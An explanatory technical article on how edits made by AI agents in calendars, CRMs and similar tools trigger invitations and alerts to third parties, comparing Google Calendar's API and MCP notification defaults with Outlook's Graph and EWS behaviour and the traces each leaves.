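# Notifications, invitations and alerts that AI agents' edits send to other people

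## How an edit turns into a message to someone else

Calendars, shared documents, code repositories and ticket systems send messages when something in them changes. Creating a meeting sends invitations, mentioning someone in a comment alerts them, and reassigning a ticket emails its new owner. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling software tools on a user's behalf, now make many of these changes, and their edits can trigger the same messages as a person's. Some of those messages go to people who had no part in the task, while the agent usually receives only confirmation that its edit succeeded.

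In 2020, Adam Engst, who publishes the Apple newsletter TidBITS, used Siri to set a reminder for himself and unintentionally sent invitations to two colleagues. He described the mishap in TidBITS's *Be Careful When Scheduling Events Using Siri*. Engst and two fellow board members of a running club had agreed by email to hold a Zoom call. The next morning, he told Siri on his Apple Watch to "schedule a call with Mickie and Gary for today at noon." Siri had him pick the right Gary from his contacts, created an event titled only "Call", and invited both colleagues without telling him. The event went into Google Calendar, which by default added a video link to any event he created with other attendees. At noon, Engst and Mickie met on Zoom, while Gary sat alone in a Google video call for ten minutes.

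By default, Siri treated the names of contacts as a guest list, and Google Calendar then added a video call because the event had guests. Engst later realised that he had missed two hints, the prompt about which Gary he meant and the disappearance of the names from the title. He thought that if he had asked for a call with "FLRC colleagues" (FLRC is the club's initials), Siri would have found no such contact and invited nobody.

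Siri in 2020 was much simpler than a current agent, but agents make the same kind of edit. Anthropic's *Google Calendar*, which links its Claude models to a user's calendar, includes tools for creating and deleting events. Each use of a tool is a tool call, which consists of the agent's request, with parameters such as a title, a time and a list of guests, and the reply. A connector is the software that turns the call into a request to Google Calendar. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude inherits the user's permissions in the connected service when it works through a connector. It can therefore invite anyone the user can invite.

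Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that platforms use to offer tools to agents. Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to its July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory alone, with millions of daily users.

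Mickie and Gary were third parties to Engst's request: people other than the user and the agent whom an effect of the task reaches. What reached them was a notification, a term that covers any email, invitation, push alert or in-app alert that a platform sends because something changed. (The Model Context Protocol specification uses the same word for one-way technical messages between an agent's software and a server, which are a different matter.)

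### From the saved edit to the sent message

Many sales and support teams keep customer records in Salesforce, and its *Triggers and Order of Execution* lists, in order, the twenty steps the platform follows to save one. When an agent creates a case, the record of a customer's complaint, the platform loads the new values, checks them, runs any custom code the company has attached, and in step 7 writes the record to the database without yet making it final. It then runs the rules that administrators have set up in advance. Assignment rules (step 9) give the case an owner, auto-response rules (step 10) pick a reply to the customer, and workflow rules, escalation rules and further automations follow. Salesforce commits the change, making it final, in step 19. In step 20 it sends email and does other work that waits for the commit.

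If a workflow rule changes a field, Salesforce updates the record again and runs the company's custom code one more time. If the case counts toward a running total on a parent record, such as the customer's account, Salesforce also saves the parent, and then possibly the parent's own parent. Custom code attached to any of these records may send its own messages.

Other platforms differ in the details but follow the same general sequence. The platform saves the edit and checks it against its stored notification rules, which determine which changes trigger messages and who receives them. It then identifies the recipients, picks a channel for each, often based on that person's preferences, and sends the messages. One colleague might get an email, another a badge in an app, and a third nothing because they have muted the project. The platform replies to the agent separately, and that reply may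 arrive before the first message has gone out.

A calendar service that Nylas built for agents shows how separate the two branches are. According to Nylas' *How Agent Account calendars work*, the agent lists an event's participants and sets a field named notify_participants to true or false. This is a notify parameter, a field in the tool call that tells the platform whether to send anything. If it is true, each participant receives an invitation. Otherwise, the event saves without notifying anyone. But invitations count toward a daily sending quota, and if the account has exceeded it, Nylas still saves the event but skips the invitations without a warning. An agent that relies on a successful save as evidence may therefore have alerted people without knowing it, as Siri did for Engst, or may report that it has invited people who received no invitation.

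### Why the reply describes the object and leaves out the messages

A convention of software design explains much of this. Google's *Standard methods*, part of the company's guidance for people who build programming interfaces, states that the response to a request that creates something "must be the resource itself." A request to create a book must therefore return the book, with all its fields filled in, rather than a separate kind of response. Google has the same pattern for updates. The convention makes interfaces predictable, since a program that can read a book can read every reply about books.

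A reply that returns only the edited object, such as a book, has no place for an email sent about it, because the email is not a property of the object. A calendar event does include its guest list, so an agent that gets the event back can see who is on it, but the list looks the same whether or not the platform emailed those people. The agent's own instruction about notifying guests also tends to be missing from the reply. Nylas's sample request puts the notify parameter in the web address rather than in the event, and Google's guidance puts most fields that do not belong to the object in the web address too.

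A second reason is how the software is structured. Microsoft's *Domain events*, a chapter in a guide for software developers, advises them to separate the code that saves something from the code that reacts to it. When a customer places an order, the ordering code signals that an order has started, which triggers separate pieces of code called handlers. One may check the payment method, and another may cause an email to be sent to the buyer. The design deliberately leaves the number of handlers open. To give customers who have spent more than $6,000 a 10% discount and email them about it, a developer might need to add only one handler, without changing the ordering code. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the ordering code, the natural place to compose a reply, has no list of the handlers that will react. Developers may also choose to run the handlers after the save is final,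 in which case the save can succeed and an email can still fail.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification for tools, a result can contain text, images, audio, links, embedded files and structured data, together with an error flag. It has no field reserved for messages to other people, but developers can add one to their own tool's structured output or write "invitations sent to two guests" in the text. If they do neither, any message the platform sends is an unreported notification, meaning one that the platform's reply to the tool call doesn't mention.

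The protocol also lets a tool pause mid-call and ask the user to confirm. In the July 2026 release post, the head of product at the database company Supabase names two intended uses, confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data. A calendar tool could ask in the same way before it emails a dozen people.

### Three ways onto the list of recipients

In the simplest case, the edit itself names the recipient, such as a guest in a calendar event or the person assigned a ticket. The name or address is a parameter of the tool call, so the agent and anyone who checks the call beforehand can see it. It remains uncertain whether the platform will send a message, because that depends on its defaults.

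Platforms also identify recipients from the text of an edit. Usually this happens through a mention, a name written with an @ sign in a comment or description, which causes the platform to alert that person or team. In 2014 the blogger Terence Eden reported, in *Another Google Privacy Flaw*, that Google Calendar added people as guests if their email address merely appeared in an event's title. Eden's wife had typed herself a reminder to email her boss about a pay rise, dated some months ahead. Moments later the boss accepted the meeting, according to the account quoted in Cult of Android's *Think Twice Before Adding Email Addresses To Your Google Calendar Events*. A commenter under Eden's post objected that the full editing form showed a pop-up about sending invitations. That was true, but it didn't help people who used the quick form. An agent that works through a connector is in a similar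 position, since it sees only what the tool returns. But because the agent writes the text, it can still guard against unintended alerts of this kind if it knows which strings the platform treats as names.

Recipients can also come from lists and rules that the platform has stored. Watchers, who subscribed to an item or were subscribed automatically, are notified when it changes. Code owners receive review requests when a change touches files they are responsible for. Automations send the messages an administrator previously configured. *Outlook Auto-Sending Strange Messages to Leads from Synced Calendar Events* (lutzsucceed, 2025), an April 2025 thread on Microsoft's support forum, describes a company that synchronised a calendar from its customer database to Outlook. The synchronisation worked, but Outlook began sending strange confirmation emails to sales leads. Two days later a technician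 switched off a feature in the customer database and the emails appeared to stop, although the poster still did not know where their wording had come from. This is a single forum thread, but the people involved had set up the calendar themselves and could not tell what it would send.

Recipients drawn from stored lists and rules are the hardest for an agent to foresee, because they appear in neither the parameters nor the text of its call. To predict them, the agent would have to find the rule, work out whether the edit meets its conditions, and look up who is on the list today. It may lack the tools or permission to do any of this. Public documentation shows that Salesforce has auto-response rules, but not what a particular company has put in them. Past experience is not a reliable guide either, because under the design Microsoft recommends, a developer can add a new email next week without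 touching the code that the agent calls.

Human approval has the same limitation. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the call's inputs first. By default, Anthropic requires the user's approval for each action that Claude takes through its Google connectors. In Auto mode, actions can run without approval unless an automated check flags them. Someone who reads the inputs will notice an unexpected guest and may notice a stray mention. But the inputs don't list watchers or automations, so even a careful reader can't tell from them whether the edit will notify anyone that way.

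### What a stray message does

A notification reveals at least that the user is planning something. The boss in Eden's story already knew that a talk about pay was coming, since the two women had agreed on it, but the invitation showed her a reminder that her employee had written only for herself. In *Stop iOS from adding contacts to events automatically*, on a Mac users' forum, dingobiatch described asking Siri to create an event called "email bob about cancelling", which put Bob on the guest list.

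The message also tends to carry the user's name, because the agent works through the user's account. The recipient has no particular reason to think that anyone else wrote it. Engst minded this even apart from the mix-up because, as a writer, he preferred to word his own invitations. Nylas avoids the problem by giving each agent its own address to send invitations from, but an agent that works through a person's existing calendar lacks that separation.

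Deleting the edit seldom undoes the message and can trigger a new one. The forum user removed the event after an hour, and Bob promptly emailed to ask what there was to cancel. In *Siri and calendar invites*, a post on another forum, a patient deleted a private entry for a dental appointment and the dentist telephoned to ask why. These are anecdotes, but the mechanism behind them is ordinary. On Nylas's service, deleting an event with notification sends another email, while deleting it without notification leaves the meeting in everyone else's calendar. With the flaw that Eden found, according to Techlicious, Google sent no email until the user deleted the entry.

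### Four questions for any platform

What an agent can do about this depends on the platform. Platforms differ on four questions, and Engst's calendar entry is the first example.

- **What triggers a message?** For Engst it was the name of a contact in a spoken request. The comments under his article include a guess that any phrasing with a contact's name in it would do the same, and a report that putting the name in quotation marks did not help.
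- **What happens by default?** This matters most when a tool call leaves the notify parameter out, or when the tool has none. Siri's default was to invite, and Google Calendar's was to attach a video link.
- **Can anyone turn it off?** A switch may sit in the tool call, in the user's settings or with an administrator, and an agent can normally reach only the first. Engst could disable the video link in his Google settings. He found no way to stop Siri from sending invitations, short of never naming a contact.
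- **What trace remains?** A trace is any record from which someone can later learn that a notification went out, and to whom. Engst's calendar did hold one, since Mickie had accepted the invitation, but he noticed it only when he sat down to write the article.

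## Google Calendar: one event, two different defaults

Google documents two ways for an agent to add an event to someone's Google Calendar, and they have opposite defaults. If a tool call doesn't specify whether to email guests, the ordinary programming interface (the Google Calendar API) appears to save the event without notifying them. The tools Google built specifically for agents notify every guest by default. If a user asks an agent to schedule lunch with Priya on Friday, Priya may or may not get an email, depending on which route the connector's developer chose.

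If Priya uses Google Calendar, the event will normally appear there even without an email, but if she uses Outlook, the event can reach her only by email.

### How an invitation travels by email

Google can handle events between Google users internally. According to Google's developer guide *Create events*, a new event appears on every guest's main Google Calendar under the same event ID. When the organiser moves the meeting, Google moves it for those guests too.

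A guest on another calendar system keeps a separate copy of the event that Google cannot edit. Three internet standards let the two systems coordinate. iCalendar (RFC 5545) defines how to write an event as text, iTIP (RFC 5546) defines the messages organisers and guests exchange about it, and iMIP (RFC 6047) defines how to send those messages by email.

The organiser's system first sends a REQUEST message containing the time, the organiser, the guests and a unique identifier for the event. The message travels in an ordinary email, as a calendar attachment or embedded part, so the guest can read the text while their calendar program reads the data. The program stores a copy under the identifier. When the guest accepts, the program sends back a REPLY, and the organiser's system updates the guest list. To move the meeting, the organiser's system sends another REQUEST with the same identifier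 and a higher sequence number, and the guest's program replaces its old copy. To cancel the meeting, the organiser's system sends a CANCEL message.

If any of these emails is missing, the two calendars no longer match. For example, a guest who never receives the second REQUEST still sees the old time, with no sign that it is wrong. Google (2018) reported that some systems did not update an event without an email, so their users sometimes had outdated details. For this reason, since October 2018, guests who don't use Google Calendar have always received an email when a person creates, changes or deletes an event in Google Calendar. When prompted to notify guests, the person can still choose "Don't send", but that choice applies only to guests who use Google Calendar.

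Those other guests don't need a calendar program to respond. According to Google's *Invite people to your Calendar event*, the email has links for Yes, No and Maybe.

### The ordinary API is quiet by default

Google added a parameter called sendUpdates to the API on the same day in 2018. It is a notify parameter with three values, which Google's *Events* reference lists as follows:

- "all" notifies every guest.
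- "externalOnly" notifies only guests who do not use Google Calendar.
- "none" notifies nobody.

"External" guests here are those who don't use Google Calendar, whichever company they work for. A colleague who keeps a calendar elsewhere is therefore external.

The reference gives the default for sendUpdates as "false", which is not one of the parameter's three values. It is probably left over from sendNotifications, the older on-off parameter that sendUpdates replaced, which also defaulted to false. The natural reading is that Google sends nothing if the caller leaves sendUpdates out. The sample code in Google's developer guide leaves it out when creating an event with two guests. A developer who copies the sample into a connector will have built a tool that adds guests without emailing them, possibly without having thought about it.

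An agent using such a connector may then tell its user that it has invited four people when two of them have no way of knowing about the meeting, which is the reverse of Engst's problem with Siri.

Google warns that when a program creates an event with an explicit "none", Calendar might still send some emails, and it does not specify which. An agent that passed "none" can therefore truthfully report only that it asked for no emails, because someone may still have received one.

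The documentation of Google's .NET library has a stronger warning. *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum* lists "significant adverse effects" of "none", including events that do not reach external calendars and events that some users lose altogether. The first effect follows from how iTIP works. Google's release notes give migration as an example of when "none" is useful. A company that copies thousands of old meetings into Google Calendar doesn't want to invite everyone to them again. Google now suggests a separate import function even for migrations.

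Google doesn't explain how a user could lose an event altogether, but guests' own settings suggest one way. By default, Google says, an event is added to a guest's calendar when their email account receives the invitation. Google's *Prevent unwanted invitations from being added to your calendar* (2021) introduced a setting that adds an event only after the guest has responded to the emailed invitation. Another option adds events only from known senders, which excludes, for example, people outside the organisation or people the guest has never dealt with. A guest who has chosen the email option but receives no email can't respond to it, so the meeting might be on the organiser's calendar, with that guest's name on it, but not on the guest's. This is an inference from separate help pages, which don't discuss the combination.

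"None" also doesn't reliably keep an event private, because the event can still appear on the calendars of guests who use Google. In the 2014 case of the boss's email address in an event title, the boss accepted within moments, although according to Techlicious, Google sent no email until the user deleted the entry. The boss may have seen the reminder on their own Google Calendar.

An agent adding an event for its user alone should leave the guest list empty and put people's names, but not their email addresses, in the title. The current API has a separate field for guests, so there is less reason to expect a repeat of the 2014 problem, but leaving addresses out of the title is still an easy precaution.

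By default, each guest can see the other guests and invite more people, though the caller can change both settings. A client who receives an agent's invitation may therefore learn which of their competitors are also coming.

### Google's tools for agents notify everyone by default

Google opened its Calendar MCP server to developers as a preview on 22 April 2026. A connected agent can create events with the create_event tool and change them with update_event. Both tools have a notification setting, notificationLevel, which can be NONE, EXTERNAL_ONLY or ALL. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* gives ALL as the default for both.

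The documentation is not entirely clear about this default. The list of values includes an entry for an unspecified level, for which Google says the effective level "depends on the action." The parameter's description is explicit, though, so an agent that leaves the parameter out should expect emails to go to everyone. A careful agent will set a value.

EXTERNAL_ONLY is defined more vaguely than externalOnly, its counterpart in the ordinary API. The definition refers to "external attendees" without mentioning Google Calendar. It may mean attendees who don't use Google Calendar, as externalOnly does, or it may mean people outside the user's organisation. A client who uses Google Calendar at another company would be notified only under the second reading.

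Google does not say why the defaults differ. Perhaps it is because programs using the ordinary API often copy or synchronise events in bulk, while a person who asks an assistant to set up a meeting usually wants the guests to know. ALL is the better default for that request, but a worse one for small edits. If an agent corrects a typo in the description of a meeting with thirty guests and omits notificationLevel, it asks Google to email all thirty.

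Google has changed a calendar default before. In September 2020 it stopped automatically adding video links to events created through the API, so that third-party programs would not add them unintentionally. Adding links automatically is the kind of default that left Gary alone in a video call, although it is unclear whether Siri's event went through the API. The new agent tools also leave the link out by default.

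Neither tool reports which emails it sent. The reply to create_event contains the event's times, organiser, guests, attachments, video link and colour, but not who received an email or which notificationLevel Google applied. The guest list doesn't show whether an email was sent either, because at first it normally just marks each new guest as not having responded.

The agent can read the event again later and check the responses. If a guest has accepted, they evidently found out about the meeting somehow. If a guest hasn't responded, the agent can't tell whether they ignored an email or never got one. With the ordinary API, a caller can also set a maximum number of guests to return, and if the event has more, Google returns only the participant's own entry.

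Either route requires only permission to edit the user's events. Google has no separate permission for emailing guests, so a user who lets an agent manage a calendar also lets it email any address it adds to a guest list. Google nevertheless classes create_event in its risk label as a tool that deals only with internal entities.

### Approval and the self-mode toolset

According to Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server*, its servers for agents pause before sensitive actions, such as sending emails or changing shared calendar events, and send the user a form to approve or refuse them. This check runs on Google's side, in addition to any confirmation in the agent's own application, and an administrator can set policies for it.

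This only works if the application can display the form. For applications that can't, Google provides a second address for the same server, which Google's *MCP Reference* calls the "self-mode" toolset. This address offers only the tools and results that work without such a form under Google's default policy. A call may still need approval, depending on the policy and on what the call would change. Programs that run unattended can likewise carry out only the actions that need no interactive approval.

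The name suggests that self-mode is for things that concern only the user, such as blocking out an hour for lunch. But Google's setup guide doesn't list the calendar tools that self-mode leaves out, and it doesn't specify whether an agent in self-mode can create an event with guests. A developer can find out which tools exist in self-mode by requesting the server's current list, but that won't show which calls will need approval.

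The full toolset leaves a similar gap. Changing a shared event counts as sensitive, and so does sending an email. Creating a new event with four guests arguably amounts to both, though it doesn't literally match either description, and the guide doesn't specify whether it counts as sensitive. The guide also doesn't specify whether the approval form shows the notification level or who would be notified. A user who approves "move the meeting to 3 p.m." may not realise that the approval also covers sending four emails.

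### Four guests and three edits

Suppose an agent creates a meeting for its user, Lena, with four guests who all have email notifications switched on. Amir and Beth are colleagues who use Google Calendar. Carlos and Dana work for a client and use a different calendar system. The next day the agent moves the meeting to a later hour, and the day after that it deletes the meeting.

The table shows how many emails to guests Google's documentation leads one to expect.

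| Route and setting | Created | Moved | Deleted | Total | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API, "all" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Amir and Beth may get calendar alerts in place of emails |
| API, "externalOnly" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | The count changes if a client uses Google Calendar |
| API, "none" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Some emails might still go out |
| API, left out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | sendUpdates has no stated default for moving or deleting |
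| MCP tools, ALL | 4 | 4 | 0 to 4 | 8 to 12 | What the deletion tool sends |
| MCP tools, EXTERNAL_ONLY | 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 | The same, and what "external" means |
| MCP tools, NONE | 0 | 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | What the deletion tool sends |
| MCP tools, left out | 4 | 4 | 0 to 4 | 8 to 12 | The same, and the "unspecified" level |

The zeros in the fourth row are uncertain because Google states a default for sendUpdates only when a program creates an event. For changes and deletions, Google's *Events* reference lists the three values but no default. In both cases, the older on-off parameter still defaults to false, which is the best available reason to expect no notifications.

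The total in the first row depends on which of two sources is right. According to Google's developer guide, every guest whom "all" covers gets an email. According to *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API*, an answer on the developer forum of Nylas, whose agent calendars send invitations through a true-or-false field, Google decides how to notify each guest, and guests on Google Calendar usually get only a calendar notification. If that is right, the total falls from twelve emails to six, plus six alerts inside Google Calendar. Google's guide deserves more weight than a forum answer, but the answer comes from people who work with the interface. A trial with a few test accounts would be better evidence than either.

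According to the same answer, Nylas translates true into "all" and false into "none", so its users cannot choose Google's third option, "externalOnly". If an agent working through Nylas avoids emailing Amir and Beth, Carlos and Dana get no email either, which carries the risks Google describes for "none". For Outlook, Nylas rejects false.

Other details of the example could change the number of emails. If the client's staff used Google Calendar, Carlos and Dana would no longer count as external, and "externalOnly" would produce no emails. If one of the four addresses belonged to a mailing group, the number could be far higher. Google limits an event to 200 guests, but a single invited group can have up to 100,000 members. An agent that counts the entries on its guest list may therefore greatly undercount the people it is about to reach.

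Some recipients don't appear on the list at all. Many managers share their calendars with an assistant. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* explains that a guest can let people with access to their calendar see invitations the guest hasn't answered yet. Beth's assistant could therefore know about Lena's meeting before Beth does.

### Deleting the event is another message

Google's *Events* reference lists a separate sendUpdates parameter for deletion, with the same three values. Under "all", Google tells the guests that the meeting is cancelled. In iTIP terms, Carlos and Dana receive a CANCEL, and their calendar programs can mark or remove their copies. An agent that creates the event by mistake and then deletes it will have sent eight emails when the user wanted none.

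Deleting an event quietly can be worse than sending one more email. If Carlos and Dana accepted the original invitation and the agent deletes the event with "none", the meeting disappears from Lena's calendar but stays in theirs, and they may well turn up for it.

The opposite mismatch occurs if the agent creates the event with "none" and deletes it with "all". Carlos and Dana would then receive a cancellation of a meeting that nobody had told them about. Something similar seems to have happened in the earlier story, when the patient deleted a private calendar entry and his dentist then called him.

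The right setting for a deletion depends on what Google sent when the event was created, and the event doesn't contain that information. If the agent created the event, it has to remember its earlier call. If a person or another program did, the agent can ask the user or look for guests who have responded, since a guest who has accepted should hear about the cancellation.

When an agent successfully deletes an event through the API, Google returns an empty response, which doesn't include the guest list. The agent needs to read the event before deleting it to be able to report afterwards who was on it.

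The Japanese edition of Google's *MCP Reference* illustrates delete_event with only an event ID, so it's unclear whether guests are notified or whether the caller can control this. That edition also tells agents to use a different tool, respond_to_event, to cancel or decline a meeting, and gives "cancel my next meeting" as an example request. That tool only records the user's answer, which suits a guest who can't attend. If the user is the organiser and wants to call the meeting off, declining it may leave everyone else still expecting to meet.

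Other companies that offer calendar tools have put the warning where the agent will read it. In its *DeleteCalendarEvent* description, Macro warns the agent that attendees are notified immediately and that a deletion cannot be undone, and tells it to confirm with the user first. The warning is especially important because Macro deletes the whole series of a recurring event by default, so an agent that meant to cancel one week's meeting could cancel them all and notify every guest. OpenWork Labs includes the confirmation in the function's title, *Delete/cancel a Google Calendar event after explicit confirmation*.

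An agent can also cancel someone's invitation without deleting anything. When a program changes an event through the API's patch function, any list it supplies replaces the existing one. If Lena asks the agent to add a fifth guest, Elif, and the agent sends a guest list containing only Elif, Google removes the other four, who may receive cancellations if the agent requested notifications. The update_event tool avoids this problem by using separate fields for adding and removing guests.

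### The record that administrators can read

Google does keep a record of these messages for organisations that use Workspace, its paid suite for businesses. The calendar section of the Workspace audit log has an entry type called notification_triggered. According to Google, each entry includes:

- the recipient's email address
- the method, such as an email or a pop-up alert
- the type, which distinguishes a new event from a changed or cancelled one
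- the ID of the notification message
- the calendar and event concerned, and the route by which the request arrived, such as the web page, a phone app or the API.

This is nearly everything the reply to the tool call leaves out. In Lena's case, with "all" at every step, an administrator could look up the event's ID and expect to find three batches of entries, one each for the invitation, the move and the cancellation. The administrator could also check whether Amir and Beth received emails or alerts, which would settle the disagreement between Google's guide and the forum answer.

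A log entry shows that Google triggered a notification, but the email may still have gone to a spam folder. Google's description refers to notifications for "a user", so the log may not always list guests outside the organisation.

Lena's agent can't read this log with its calendar permission. The log is part of Google's administration interface, which requires separate authorisation and an account with administrator rights. Google's sample request covers all users in the organisation, which is a good reason not to give every employee's assistant access to the log. An agent that inherits an ordinary employee's access has no more right to the log than the employee does, and someone with a personal Gmail account has no administrator to ask.

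Entries in Google's audit logs can also take minutes or longer to appear, so an agent with administrator access that checks the log right after its call might find nothing and wrongly conclude that nobody received an email.

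## Outlook: invitations that the sender cannot switch off

Outlook sends invitations when an agent creates an event with attendees, and the agent can't choose whether to notify them, as it can with Google. If Lena's company used Outlook, her agent couldn't add Amir, Beth, Carlos and Dana to a meeting without emailing all four.

Agents can reach Outlook calendars through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365. When an agent's connector sends Graph an event with a title, times and a list of attendees, "the server sends invitations to all the attendees," according to Microsoft. Graph replies with 201 Created, a standard success code, and a copy of the event. As with Google, sending invitations this way requires only permission to edit the calendar, so an agent that isn't allowed to send email can still make Outlook email up to 500 people, the attendee limit for one event.

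The reply doesn't list the invitations, but its isDraft field suggests whether they were sent. Microsoft defines the field as true if the user has changed a meeting in Outlook but hasn't sent the changes to attendees, and false if all the changes have been sent or the event has no attendees. If an event has four attendees and isDraft is false, Outlook has presumably sent them the event, though the field doesn't show who received an email or when.

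If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent may repeat the call and create a second meeting, which sends a second set of invitation emails. Graph has an optional field, transactionId, that lets the server recognise the repeated request. The sample code in Practical 365's *Add, Update, Cancel, and Remove Calendar Events* includes it for this reason.

### No parameter suppresses the invitations

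López Arellano (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to schedule a meeting without sending anything to the attendees' inboxes (*I want to create an event using the Microsoft Graph API*). Microsoft's support replied that this was not currently possible and that many users had asked. Support also called it "a known limitation" in a reply to Jawahar (*How to stop default mail triggers when creating an calendar events*). Jawahar had tried turning off the online-meeting option, which didn't help, and complained that Outlook was emailing employees even about events with past dates.

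Microsoft does not appear to have added a switch since then. Its May 2026 list of event properties includes one that hides attendees from each other and one that sets whether the organiser requests a response, but none that stops the invitation from being sent. In September 2026, Glen Scales, who writes a newsletter for email developers, still described the lack of such an option as one of the "remaining gaps" in Graph.

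Developers have been asking for years for a way to turn these emails off. Nicolas760 (2021) requested one in *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*. He or she wanted to synchronise a company's own software with Outlook without emailing people about past events or meetings they had already heard about elsewhere. The request still had the status "New" in January 2026. Several commenters were moving old calendars to Microsoft 365 and didn't want to invite everyone again to meetings from years ago. One developer already let Google Calendar users choose whether to send notifications, and was reluctant to support Outlook without the same option. A company said it couldn't offer a service that copies school timetables into Outlook, because pupils and teachers would get emails about their lessons.

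### The older interface has a silent option

Exchange Web Services (EWS) is an older interface to the same calendars. A program that creates a meeting through EWS chooses one of three values, which Microsoft describes as follows:

- SendToNone saves the meeting without sending invitations.
- SendOnlyToAll sends invitations to all attendees but keeps no copy in the organiser's Sent Items folder.
- SendToAllAndSaveCopy sends the invitations and keeps a copy.

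The same three values apply to deletion, according to Microsoft's *CalendarItemCreateOrDeleteOperationType Enumeration*, so a program can also delete a meeting without sending a cancellation.

However, suppressing invitations can keep a meeting out of attendees' calendars. According to Microsoft's *2.2.5.1 t:CalendarItemCreateOrDeleteOperationType Simple Type*, SendToNone puts the meeting only in the organiser's calendar. Attendees have no entry because the invitation creates it. Google, by contrast, can add an event to its own users' calendars without sending an email.

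This matters because the developers making the request want different things. SendToNone suits a company moving old calendars, which can copy each person's calendar separately so that everyone keeps their meetings without needing an invitation. The timetable company wants lessons to appear in pupils' calendars without emails, but SendToNone would leave those calendars empty. If Microsoft just copied the old option into Graph, it would solve only the first company's problem.

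The old option will also soon disappear from Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Exchange Online EWS, Your Time is Almost Up* (2026) set out a staged shutdown. Starting in October 2026, Microsoft blocks EWS in organisations that haven't arranged to keep it, although their administrators can temporarily turn it back on. On 1 April 2027, Microsoft will shut it down permanently, with no exceptions. Redmond (2026), in *Exchange Web Services Enters the Final Mile*, reported in October that the April date still stood. He thought the January 2024 attack, in which intruders used EWS to take data from Microsoft, underlined the need to retire EWS.

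Companies that run their own Exchange servers will keep EWS and its silent option. For everyone else, a replacement by April looks unlikely, because Microsoft's *deprecation of ews exchange online* did not include silent meetings in its list of the main features still missing from Graph as of December 2025.

### What the workarounds lose

In its answer to Jawahar, Microsoft suggests creating the event without attendees and adding them afterwards, but warns that adding them may still send notifications. It probably does, since Nicolas760 complained about emails from updates as well as from new events. The method therefore only delays the emails, but the delay can be useful. Lena's agent could prepare the meeting, show it to her, and add the attendees once she approves.

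Microsoft defines isDraft as a record of what the user has done in Outlook, and neither support answer suggests that an agent set it to true to create a draft and hold back the invitations. Even if this worked, the attendees would have nothing in their calendars until someone sent the draft. It is safer for the agent to write out the proposed meeting in its conversation with the user before calling Graph.

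As with Google, the most dependable way to avoid emails is to leave the attendee list empty, so that the event is only on the user's own calendar. The people the user is meeting then can't accept or decline, and they won't hear if the meeting moves. The user may also lose the room, because a program books a room in Outlook by inviting the room's mailbox, and the server accepts or declines depending on whether the room is free. The agent could invite only the room, which should reserve it without emailing Lena's four guests.

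Graph also lets a program create events in any calendar it has permission to edit, so one with access to every pupil's calendar could give each pupil a separate copy of a lesson with no attendees. This would probably suit the timetable company, though its program would have to move or delete every copy itself because the copies aren't linked. It wouldn't help Lena much, because her agent can't write to the calendars of Carlos and Dana at the client. An assistant for one employee shouldn't normally have such wide access to colleagues' calendars anyway.

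The support answer to Jawahar also proposes using Teams, Microsoft's chat and video-call software, to schedule channel meetings, which don't send invitations to the channel's members. That works only if the right people already share a channel, and even then they may not notice the meeting.

An answer reproduced in *re importing deleted calendar event* suggests exporting events in advance and importing the saved copy if someone deletes a meeting by mistake. This could restore an old meeting, but the agent can't use it to create a new one. The answer doesn't include a test of the method.

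### Changing, cancelling and deleting

Microsoft explains which changes send emails in *Sending meeting updates with REST calendar sharing feature in legacy Outlook*, a help page for an older version of Outlook on the Mac. If the organiser adds or removes attendees, only those people receive an update, but everyone receives one if the organiser changes the time, date, subject or description. This rule is a reasonable guide to what an agent should expect from Graph, though Graph may not follow it exactly. Adding Elif to Lena's meeting would then email only Elif, but correcting a typo in the description would email all the attendees.

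People who use Outlook directly have had this problem too. In *Update a calendar invite without sending an email* (2024), a user of the new Outlook invited a large group, then noticed a one-letter typo and found no way to correct it without emailing everyone again.

An agent can at least combine its changes. Suppose Lena wants a new time, a new title and a longer description. If the agent makes three separate calls, her four guests may get twelve emails in total. A single call with all three changes should send only four.

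Graph has separate operations for cancelling and deleting a meeting. Microsoft describes cancelling as sending "a cancellation message from the organizer to all the attendees" and cancelling the meeting. A developer who used Nylas to manage Outlook calendars reported, in *Deleting Outlook events sends a lot of emails*, that deletion sent cancellations too, which Microsoft's summary of that operation, "Delete event object", doesn't mention. The developer's software created itineraries with many events over several days, so if a customer withdrew an itinerary that wasn't ready, the attendees got a large number of cancellation emails.

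An agent should therefore expect both operations to email the attendees. It should use "cancel" when its user is the organiser and wants to call off the meeting. As with Google, neither operation returns the event, so the agent should read the attendee list before using either one.

After an organiser leaves the company, an administrator can cancel that person's meetings only while their mailbox still exists, according to michev.info's *How to remove meetings from all Microsoft 365 mailboxes*. After that, the administrator has to delete the copies from the attendees' mailboxes.

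### Looking for the invitation in Sent Items

An Outlook invitation is an email that arrives in the attendee's mailbox labelled as a meeting request. Microsoft's *eventMessage resource type* calls it an event message. Because the invitation is an email, the organiser may have a copy in their Sent Items folder, a trace that the Google Calendar event doesn't leave.

Whether Graph always saves that copy is less certain. An EWS program chooses through the three values, but Graph's event properties offer no such choice. *Random notes on Calendaring/OXOCAL/OXCICAL*, from developers at grommunio, which makes an alternative to Microsoft's Exchange server, describes a message in the organiser's Sent Items, but it covers calendar behaviour in general rather than Graph. A developer can check a particular connector by inviting a test account and looking in the organiser's Sent Items folder.

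If the copy is there, an agent with permission to read Lena's mail could search Sent Items for a meeting request with the right title and check the recipients and the time. An agent with only calendar permission can't do this. Giving it access to the mailbox would expose far more than it needs to check on invitations, so Lena might prefer to look for herself.

Lena may have moved or deleted the copy, so its absence doesn't prove that nobody received an invitation. If the copy is there, it still may not show everyone who knows about the meeting, because Outlook lets attendees forward the request.

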